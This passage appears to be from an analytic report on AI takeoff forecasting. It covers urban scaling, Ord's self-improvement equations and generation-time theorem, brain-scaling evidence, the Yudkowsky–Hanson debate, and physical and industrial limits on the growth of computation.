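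The exponent for patents was less consistent. When Arcaute and colleagues included every city above 10,000 people, it was clearly above 1, but with a minimum of 50,000 they could no longer rule out 1. Some places with more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while some with fewer than 2,000 had at least one. Cambridge had far more patents than its size would suggest. An account of innovation in England would have to include universities and London, whose influence extends over the whole country.

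The estimated exponent can also depend on assumptions about noise in the data. The usual method fits a line to logarithms and assumes that cities of all sizes scatter around it by similar percentages. If small cities vary more than large ones, a better method would give them less weight, which could change the estimate. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) argues that estimates of urban exponents are sensitive to such assumptions and proposes comparing statistical models before concluding that an exponent differs from 1.

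Data from some countries support the original finding. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) shows economic output rising superlinearly in both Brazil and the United States, with very similar exponents despite the difference in wealth. Altmann also found superlinear income in Australian cities, but found German output compatible with an exponent of 1, whereas the 2007 study reported 1.13. Larger cities are probably somewhat more productive per person in many countries, but the predicted singularity requires much more than that, because the exponent would have to stay above 1 at every size, however large.

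### The equation for self-improving AI

Models of recursive self-improvement usually start with growth alone and leave out upkeep. If A is some measure of an AI system's capability or efficiency, then

dA/dt = k·A^r

where k sets the initial speed and r is the feedback exponent. A higher r means that better AI does more to speed up the next improvement. The equation has three regimes. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential but has no ceiling. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 1/((r − 1)·k) years, when A starts at 1.

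The table shows A for k = 0.5 per year.

| Feedback exponent r | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 12 | 36 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 58 | 1,024 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 | about 22,000 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 18 | 1,024 | – | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | – | – | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | – | – | – | 4 years |

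Exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to opposite long-run outcomes, but their results differ by only about 10% after two years. They also take comparable times to produce the improvements that might matter in practice. A thousandfold improvement takes 10 years with an exponent of 1.1, 14 years with 1 and 20 years with 0.9. The constant k matters just as much for improvements of this size. If k were 1 instead of 0.5, AI with an exponent of 0.9 would become 1,024 times better in ten years, exactly as much as AI with an exponent of 1.1 and a k of 0.5. A forecaster who knew only that the exponent r was below 1 could not conclude that takeoff would be slow.

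The exponent r is itself a combination of two effects. Ord derives it from Jones's growth model:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−φ)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently it uses computation. The labour available is then C·A, where C is the amount of computing power. If C stays constant, substituting this for L gives

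r = 1 + λ − φ

AI progress therefore runs away if λ is larger than φ. For example, a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.4 give r = 1.1, while raising φ to 0.6 gives r = 0.9. Economists' estimates of λ and φ have wide margins of error. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any improvement in the AI's intelligence, so it may understate what could happen.

Diminishing returns cannot produce a ceiling in this equation, however strong they are. They lower r, and can make it negative, but A keeps rising. Ord attributes this to the choice of a power law, because a more flexible equation could include a braking term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth. That term would have to represent something specific, such as a best possible algorithm or a system too complex to improve.

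The choice of unit, which can make progress in chess look linear or exponential, also affects r. If B is the logarithm of A, an r of 1 for A becomes 0 for B. If B is A squared, an r of 1.1 for A becomes 1.05 for B. These changes of unit don't alter the date of any singularity, because A and B reach infinity together. Ord therefore considers a singularity a less arbitrary feature of a model than faster-than-exponential growth.

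Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system's mean time between failures, for example, becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, while its success rate only reaches 100%. The AI evaluation organisation METR tracks a similar quantity, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still be poor at other kinds of work.

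### Growth faster than exponential without a singularity

In the power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord showed in August 2026 that this link depends on the choice of a power law. Suppose the growth rate of A is some other function f(A). A small rise in A takes a time equal to the size of the rise divided by f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these times:

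t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, there is a singularity at t*. For f(A) = A·log(A) the sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity, but it still grows faster than any exponential because its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord suggests that such a formula could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log(A), because they learn a little from one another. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A·log(A).

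Growth of this kind can still be very fast. With a constant of 0.5 per year and a starting level of 10, A passes 500 after two years and 24 million after four. After ten years it has about 149 digits. Any physical limit would have stopped the growth long before then, just as it would before a singularity.

Only a narrow range of such functions lies between exponential and singular growth, and Ord accepts that more duplication or harder ideas could easily push growth out of that range. The A·log(A) argument is weak on its own. The stronger argument comes from the time that a feedback loop takes.

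### Generation time

A differential equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. But developers have to design a new AI model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also has a generation time. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to notice, so a continuous equation works well enough, but for AI models the steps can last months or years.

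If every generation takes the same time, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. For example, f(A) = A² gives a singularity in a continuous equation, but in discrete steps the logarithm of A roughly doubles every generation, which is extremely fast but never infinite. A singularity is also impossible if generation times fall but never drop below some minimum.

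Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and A_n the level of AI after it. There is a singularity if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- A_n grows without bound.

Exceeding one of the two requirements can't make up for failing the other. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so there is no singularity however much AI improves each time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so adding a fixed amount to A in every generation would be enough to produce one. A singularity therefore depends mainly on how quickly the generations shorten, and hardly at all on the size of each improvement.

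Solomonoff's schedule, in which successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, satisfies both conditions. If the doublings instead took 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, their total time would be infinite, but a forecaster could not tell the two schedules apart during the first three years because the first two doublings would be identical. The difference would also matter little in practice, since the slower schedule would still produce 82 doublings in just under ten years, enough to multiply speed by about 5 × 10^24.

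The theorem can also classify quite slow growth as singular. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. If the first generation takes a year, the singularity comes after about 101 years. Halfway through that time, A has gained only about 70, but generations are already shorter than the time light needs to cross an atom, so the equation stops describing anything physical long before A becomes large.

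Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same.

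Suppose no generation in Solomonoff's sequence can take less than a month. Speed doubles five times in just under four years, as in the original schedule, and then doubles every month. Growth is exponential from that point, with speed multiplying by about 4,100 each year. If the minimum is six months, the exponential phase begins after three doublings, and speed multiplies by four each year. The minimum generation time therefore matters far more for takeoff speed than whether the original equation had a singularity. The animal and urban exponents give no information about this minimum, which depends on how long it takes to train models, run experiments and make chips.

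Generation time differs from doubling time, which forecasters quote more often. If each generation improved AI by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time could shrink towards zero while every generation still took a year. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity in a finite time.

### What measurements of growth can settle

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that this pattern, if it continued, would fit growth of the form e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which outruns every exponential but has no singularity. A forecaster who assumed the power-law equation might conclude from the same data that r is above 1 and calculate a date for the singularity.

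More precise measurements would not solve the problem, because whether the sum of the generation times is finite depends on all the generations, including future ones. Slow growth over the measured range could give way to a singularity later, and rapid growth could fade, as it does in young turkeys. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. An r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but limited evidence. It would help to know whether r is rising or falling and how much further the generation time could shrink.

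Even if the power law were correct, errors in r would matter most when r is close to 1, where the regimes meet. With k = 0.5 as before, an estimate of r = 1.05 ± 0.1 gives a singularity in 40 years at its central value, in about 13 years at its upper end, and never at its lower end. Measures of AI capability are so rough that estimating r to within 0.1 would be a good result.

Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. A firm minimum generation time for the whole loop would rule out a singularity whatever the value of r, but it would not guarantee a slow takeoff. If AI made research ten times faster and left the curve otherwise unchanged, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

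## Comparisons of brains and the lessons drawn from human evolution

Brains provide the closest biological evidence on how a system's size relates to its intelligence, a relationship that none of the growth equations describes. Some forecasters compare the brains of living species, while others ask how human ancestors became so much more capable within a few million years.

### Neurons, wiring and energy

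The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the nuclei of brain cells to test biologists' long-held assumption that all mammals' brains scale in the same way, which would make brain size a fair guide to the number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares neuron counts with the mass of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, in 41 species. The mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in the other mammals. With ten times as many neurons, a primate's cortex is about 12 times as heavy, but another mammal's is about 49 times as heavy because its neurons also get larger.

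Each half of the cortex has a volume of about 22 cubic centimetres in both the capybara, a rodent, and the bonnet macaque, a primate. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) reports 830 million neurons in that volume for the macaque and 153 million for the capybara. If we extend the rodent trend from the capybara, a cortex with the 16 billion neurons of a human's would weigh about 30 kilograms, whereas a real human cortex weighs 1.2 kilograms.

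The cortex consists of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, and white matter, the long fibres that link distant regions. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski proposed that white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.23 in all mammals. If every patch of cortex sends out the same bundle of fibres, and the fibres lengthen with the width of the brain, the exponent should be 4/3. Larger brains have a slightly thicker cortex, and so less surface for their volume, which lowers the exponent. Others have measured similar exponents. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, found 1.28 in 45 species, and Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, found 1.16.

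The agreement partly depends on comparing one volume with another. The exponents of Ventura-Antunes and colleagues show what happens when neurons are the measure of size:

| Quantity | Compared with | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the cortex | number of neurons | 1.65 | 0.97 |
| Volume of white matter | volume of grey matter | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Volume of white matter | number of neurons | 2.01 | 1.08 |

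Doubling the number of neurons quadruples the white matter in rodents but only about doubles it in primates. Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, later rejected the universal law, along with the idea that brains minimise their wiring. Forecasters also have to choose what to measure in AI, since the number of chips, the number of adjustable parameters in a model and the computation used to train it do not necessarily grow at the same rate.

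*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that, across six species from mouse to human, the brain's energy use rises with its mass to the power 0.87, but with its number of neurons to the power 0.99. Energy use per neuron differs by a factor of only 1.4 among these species, although the number of neurons differs 1,200-fold. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, which is what we'd expect if its 86 billion neurons each used the usual amount. The sample is small, but it suggests that larger brains do not use less energy per neuron.

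Even the number of neurons is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 250 billion, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement.

### Activity in larger brains

Neurons in larger brains seem to fire less often. Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, explain this with neuronal avalanches, in which one neuron's firing sets off others. The average number of neurons firing at any moment is

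n = S/(D + τ)

where S is the average number of firings in an avalanche, D is its average duration, and τ is the average quiet time before the next one. Near a critical point, where activity neither dies out at once nor spreads without end, the probability of an avalanche of size s falls as s^(−α), up to a maximum size that grows with the number of neurons N as N^β. The average size then grows as N^(β(2−α)). In the group's simulated neural networks, α is about 3/2, and D and τ approach constants in large networks. If the largest avalanche grew in proportion to N, activity would grow only as the square root of N, because most avalanches stay small however large the network is.

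The simulations gave exponents of 0.37 and 0.46 for neural networks, and 0.52 and 0.60 for two models of collapsing sandpiles. The paper presents these as aligned with measurements, but its own estimates from animal data are higher, at 0.76 for rodents and 0.86 for primates. The theory correctly predicts that activity increases with the number of neurons, but it underestimates the increase. With ten times as many neurons, the simulations predict 2.3 to 4 times as much activity, while the animal data suggest 5.8 to 7.3 times as much.

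The animal estimates are also indirect, because they infer firing rates from glucose use. If every firing used the same amount of energy, Herculano-Houzel's constant energy use per neuron would imply constant firing rates and an exponent near 1. But each firing probably uses more energy in human neurons, which have more synapses and longer fibres than a rat's. The exponent also describes only how many neurons are active, and a brain with a smaller active share could still be better at solving problems.

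### Limits of brains and limits of computers

Some limits on brain size have no counterpart in computers. A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, and an adult's brain has to fit inside a skull that the neck can carry, whereas operators can expand a data centre by adding another building. Yudkowsky doubts that birth sets a hard limit even for humans, since some people have much larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

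Processors need electricity and cooling much as neurons need the glucose and oxygen that blood supplies. The comparison is only partial, because a company can buy more power, while the brain has to share a fixed food supply with the rest of the body.

Distance affects communication in both brains and data centres. Puxeddu and colleagues found that in larger brains, distance has a stronger effect on how efficiently two regions communicate, and closely connected groups of regions are more compact. Nerve signals travel at 1 to 100 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes a hundredth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain, about as long as a fast neuron takes between firings. Light in an optical fibre crosses a 300-metre data centre in 1.5 millionths of a second, but a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second completes 3,000 cycles in that time. Relative to the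 speed of its parts, the data centre is therefore much more spread out than the brain. Engineers still have to decide which parts of a model to keep close together, even though signals in fibre travel millions of times faster than nerve signals.

### Training time for a brain twice as large

Learning might limit brain size as well. In *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), the physicist Claudius Gros starts from a rule of machine learning that the resources C needed to train a network grow as the square of its number of adjustable parameters N:

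C ∝ N²

If a standard human brain takes 15 years to train, a brain twice as large would need four times as long, or 60 years. Gros adds that a network's performance often stays nearly flat for most of its training and rises late, so the larger brain would do worse than the standard one for perhaps its first 40 or 50 years. Natural selection might therefore not have favored it. Gros presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that other limits, such as energy, may have set the size of our brains.

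The weakest step is converting resources into years. C includes the number of chips as well as the time they run. It grows as N² because a network twice as large does twice the work on each example and needs about twice as many examples. A doubled brain would also have twice as many synapses working in parallel, so it could process each example in the same time. It would then need only twice as many examples, which would take 30 years at the same rate of experience.

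The late rise in performance is doubtful too. Gros cites a 2020 study of language models in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples than smaller ones to reach a given error. A larger brain that learned this way could stay ahead throughout childhood, even if it took longer to reach its full potential.

Differences between human brains provide a rough test of the square law. Among the 94 Danes in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, had between 14.7 and 32.0 billion neurons. If someone with the average of about 21 billion needed 15 years, the square law would give 7 years for the person with the fewest neurons and 35 for the person with the most. Nobody has reported differences that large. The test isn't decisive, because Gros's N is the number of connections, not neurons, and some of the variation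 may be measurement error. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion neurons.

Comparisons between species make the square law look worse. A mouse has 71 million neurons, about 1,200 times fewer than a person, so under the law it should finish learning in about five minutes, but mice take several weeks to mature. The law compares networks that differ only in size, and species differ in much more than that, but a law that fails by this much across mammals needs strong support elsewhere. Gros is probably right that larger brains take longer to learn. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes work by Barbara Finlay and colleagues that links longer development to larger adult brains in mammals from mice to humans.

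Even if the 60 years were correct, AI developers would not face the same limit, because they can train a model once and copy it, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. Under the square law, if effective compute grew tenfold a year, the largest network could still grow about 3.2-fold a year.

### What human evolution shows about returns

Yudkowsky argues that human evolution is evidence that modest changes to brains can produce large gains in ability. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar layout, yet humans can do vastly more. If each step in ability had required a brain ten times larger, our ancestors could not have taken many steps.

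Yudkowsky infers from the growth of human ancestors' brains that better "algorithms" in the brain made additional neurons more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with less energy. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses, such as the immune system.

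Evolution also showed no sign of slowing down. By Yudkowsky's dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. Yudkowsky admits that these species are arbitrary markers, but population genetics also gives reason to doubt sharply diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2·ln(P)/s generations in a population of size P. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the probability falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If each improvement to the brain had raised fitness much less than the one before, evolution would almost have stopped.

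This argument is good evidence against a law of steeply diminishing returns, but we can't derive a growth rate for AI from it. Evolution selects for fitness rather than intelligence, and a slightly cleverer animal might gain a large advantage over its rivals without being much better at research. Yudkowsky also concedes that we can learn very little from a fourfold difference in brain size about what more hardware would do for a fixed design. AI has developed differently so far. In the Google DeepMind estimate of effective compute, faster hardware and higher spending together contribute slightly more to annual growth than better algorithms do.

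The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that the target of selection may have changed. Evolution favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, which for most of history did not include the ability to build technology. Once that ability began to help them reproduce, it could improve quickly because there had been little selection for it before. AI companies already select for useful abilities, so Christiano expects no similar jump. The objection is strong for tasks that developers have worked on for years, such as coding, but weaker for abilities they have only just begun to train.

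It is also unclear what evolution corresponds to in AI. It could correspond to a single training run, or to the whole research field's search through possible designs. In the second case, a training run would correspond to one brain's lifetime of learning, and decades of research would correspond to millions of years of evolution. Evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that it was easy. Signs of complex learning in several separate branches of animals are better evidence, though these animals fall well short of human ability.

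### Individual brains or accumulated culture

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, puts more weight on culture. Humans went to the Moon with knowledge that millions of people had discovered, written down and taught. A single person raised without it would achieve little. If humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in being able to build on each other's ideas, the returns on a better brain may be much smaller than the Moon landing suggests.

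Learning to share knowledge might also be a gain that a species can make only once. Yudkowsky describes a model in which a civilisation's output depends on how well its members can combine their thinking. Raising that ability from 0% to 1% could then matter more than raising it from 1% to 99%. Developers train AI systems on human writing, so these systems start with that first gain already made.

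Yudkowsky replies that the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought very large returns, which suggests that we are not near the end of the gains from communication. He adds that AI systems could share much more than people can, by copying whole skills from one system to another. He also argues that culture depends on the brains that take part in it, since chimpanzees could not learn linear algebra however much knowledge was shared with them.

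The main question is whether the benefits of better brains and better sharing add or multiply. If they multiply, each makes the other more valuable, and we can't divide the credit for human success between them. That would equally weaken Hanson's argument for small returns on brains and Yudkowsky's attempt to estimate those returns from the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

### Reference classes and causal models

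Hanson's own forecast starts from a reference class, or set of similar past cases: four times when growth became much faster. These were the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these Hanson inferred in 2008 that another transition might be due within a century and would take a few years at most. Afterwards, the world economy would double every week to month, rather than about every 15 years as it did in 2008, so a forecast based on past cases need not predict a slow takeoff.

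Experiments on planning support this approach. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the task in detail. Detailed plans also make them more optimistic. Hanson's best argument applies the same caution to theories. Abstractions such as "optimisation power" are easy to invent, and their errors are hard to notice, so we should see them succeed on familiar problems before using them on a distant one.

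Yudkowsky prefers a causal model, which represents what produces a trend. His argument draws on the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down after the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation. Other trends can similarly fail when their causes change. Chips improved at a steady rate while human engineers designed them. If the engineers were programs that thought a million times faster, they could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and there would be no reason to expect the next generation of chips to arrive on the old schedule. Factories and experiments would still take time, but a causal model can include those delays.

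The choice of reference class is also a problem. Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement of computer chips, Hanson used economic transitions, and an online critic chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class in which no belief had come true. Yudkowsky suggests that past cases are a good guide when the new case resembles them about as closely as they resemble one another. Hanson's four transitions differ so much that AI might meet this condition. But four cases that different cannot support an estimate as exact as a doubling time of a week to a month.

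Yudkowsky's model has the opposite weakness. It predicts that faster, larger and better-designed minds would all increase growth, but it gives no rate, and Yudkowsky accepts that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. A forecaster can reduce both problems by using closely similar past cases to estimate parts of a causal model. For example, past construction times can help estimate how long a chip factory will take to build, because companies have built many of them. The forecaster would still need the causal model to estimate the effect of having AI design the chips, unless there are data from companies that have already begun to do this.

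## Calculated physical limits on computation

Thermodynamics limits every computer, regardless of who or what designs it, so forecasters can use it even if they distrust both past cases and causal models. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough research note, combines Landauer's limit with much looser estimates to examine how far effective compute could grow.

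### Landauer's limit

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it holds. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Entropy is k·ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, so the cell's entropy falls by k·ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, and the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Heat Q entering surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

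Q ≥ k·T·ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures. Cooling the computer doesn't save energy on Earth. At 30 kelvin each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, but a perfect refrigerator would need nine times that amount to move the heat into a room at 300 kelvin, so the total is the same.

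To convert bit erasures into arithmetic operations, Forethought assumes that chips use 8-bit numbers. Adding or multiplying two of these numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so the limit leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

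Newer chips have used up little of that room. NVIDIA lists 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second for a 100-megawatt site filled with its Rubin processors. Processors use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to *AI energy use* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If that share holds for Rubin, the processors perform about 1.8 × 10^13 operations per joule they use, and 6.2 orders of magnitude of room remain.

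In this estimate, only the energy per erasure comes from physics. The 10 erasures per operation are a guess, and a conventional circuit probably needs more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a stripped-down circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors per multiplication.

### Limits of present chip technology

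CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors, and Ho and colleagues calculated how efficient it could become. A transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would be unreliable, so they allow 10 to 100 times more. They then add the energy needed to charge the wires that carry signals between transistors:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

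The energy used in the wires is hard to reduce. Their capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy by a factor of 49, but below about 0.2 volts the circuits Ho and colleagues cite lose more energy through leakage than they save.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They convert this to 16-bit arithmetic and get about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Based on the Rubin figures, again with 40% of the power going to processors, the remaining improvement is about 70-fold for 16-bit numbers and 130-fold for 4-bit ones.

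Engineers may be closer to the limit than that. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a 2023 talk from Sandia, a US national laboratory, put conventional CMOS about ten times short of its ultimate low-level efficiency. The estimates may differ partly because Ho and colleagues also count savings from simpler circuits that switch fewer transistors per operation.

### Reversible computing

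Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that never discarded information could in principle fall below the limit by running a calculation forwards, copying the answer, and running the calculation backwards to restore its memory to the starting state.

Computing without erasing anything takes time and memory. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) studies a computer that can save only a limited number of intermediate states. Room for one more saved state doubles the length of calculation it can complete without erasing, but nearly triples the number of steps. Since real steps also use energy, erasing occasionally often uses less energy than never erasing. In one example with room for four saved states, a reversible step uses one unit of energy and an erasure uses eight. The best schedule then advances the calculation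 by four stages for 17 units, compared with 36 if the computer erases after every stage, a saving of just over half.

Reversible circuits also save energy by changing voltages gradually, which makes them slower. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits, the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. A chip running at a tenth of the speed would use about a tenth of the energy per operation, and ten such chips could match the original chip's output with about a tenth of the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that this suits AI, because developers already split its calculations among many processors. But the operator has to buy ten times as many chips, and steps that must run in sequence still take ten times as long. Reversible computing could therefore raise the limit on energy efficiency while slowing each cycle of a feedback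 loop.

Chips that reuse energy are still at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing that used around 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. Ordinary AI chips improve by about that much in a year.

### Estimates for software and chip production

Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, though no law of physics supports this figure. The estimate starts by assuming that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations, the number a brain would perform in 32 years at 10^15 operations a second. Extrapolating from earlier models, Forethought supposed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations. If that model knew about as much as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as much computation to learn it, so better software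 could reduce the computation needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they read and hear is poor training material, and brains had to evolve to fit inside a body. For these reasons, Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, and takes the midpoint.

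Forethought's assumption about the computation used to train GPT-6 already looks too high. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of recent leading models at around 10^26 operations, a thousand times less than Forethought assumed. With the lower figure, the same method gives 6 to 12 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 9.

The comparison with the brain is less reliable than either range suggests. Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count their operations directly, and a hundredfold error in the estimated rate would change the result by the same factor. The human figure also starts at birth, leaving out the evolution that shaped the brain. A model that writes software better than most people but is worse at learning a new job has no obvious place on a scale of human learning.

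Forethought estimated the limit on chip production from the energy AI could use. It put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and assumed this could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these would allow 300,000-fold growth, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output would add another 9 orders of magnitude, for a total of 14.

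In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie estimates that AI's share had reached about 0.5% in 2025. Reaching 10% to 30% would now take growth of only 20 to 60 times, but the total still rounds to 5 orders of magnitude. The Sun's output has been measured, but the assumption that people would let AI use so much of it does not come from physics. Energy use 3,000 times today's would equal roughly half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground.

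| Source of growth | Forethought's estimate (orders of magnitude) | With newer figures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, present technology | about 2 | about 2 | physics of transistors and wires, with guesses about design |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 | about 6 | thermodynamics, with a guess about erasures per operation |
| Software | about 12 | about 9 | rough comparison with the brain |
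| More chips, energy captured on Earth | about 5 | about 5 | sunlight, with a guess about AI's share |
| More chips, all the Sun's energy | about 14 | about 14 | the Sun's output |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Forethought gets a total of 23 orders of magnitude from better software, chips improved up to Landauer's limit, and energy captured on Earth. The newer figures add up to about 20. Among the gains possible on Earth, the least certain is also the largest in both totals.

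### Why a ceiling does not set the speed

If software efficiency triples each year, the lower of the rates that Genewein and colleagues cite for recent progress, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 25 years. At ten times that pace, tripling every five weeks, it takes 2.5 years.

Lowering the estimated limit has little effect on the time needed to reach it. Cutting the software estimate from 12 orders of magnitude to 9 removes 99.9% of the possible improvement, but if software improves threefold each year, it shortens the time needed only from 25 years to 19. The pattern is similar for chips, whose energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 70-fold gain would take 13 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take about 42.

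Ord's list of possible ceilings includes two beyond the limits of chips, neural networks, training data and the starting system. The first is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems. The second is the limit of intelligence for a given amount of resources, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Here physics limits how fast growth can happen as well as where it ends. A civilisation spreading through space at a fixed speed reaches a volume that grows as the cube of time, so each doubling of its resources takes longer than the last.

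### Factories, power and experiments

The growth of computing also depends on how fast people can build things. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and manufacturing capacity. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, to last until at least the end of 2027.

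Memory also limits what each chip can do. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin processor can perform 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second but can fetch only 19.2 trillion bytes a second from memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each 8-bit number it fetches in about 900 operations. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data may take more time than calculating.

The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, those data centres could do about 16 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 98 over five years. That growth will have to slow unless the IEA's projection is too low or efficiency improves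 faster.

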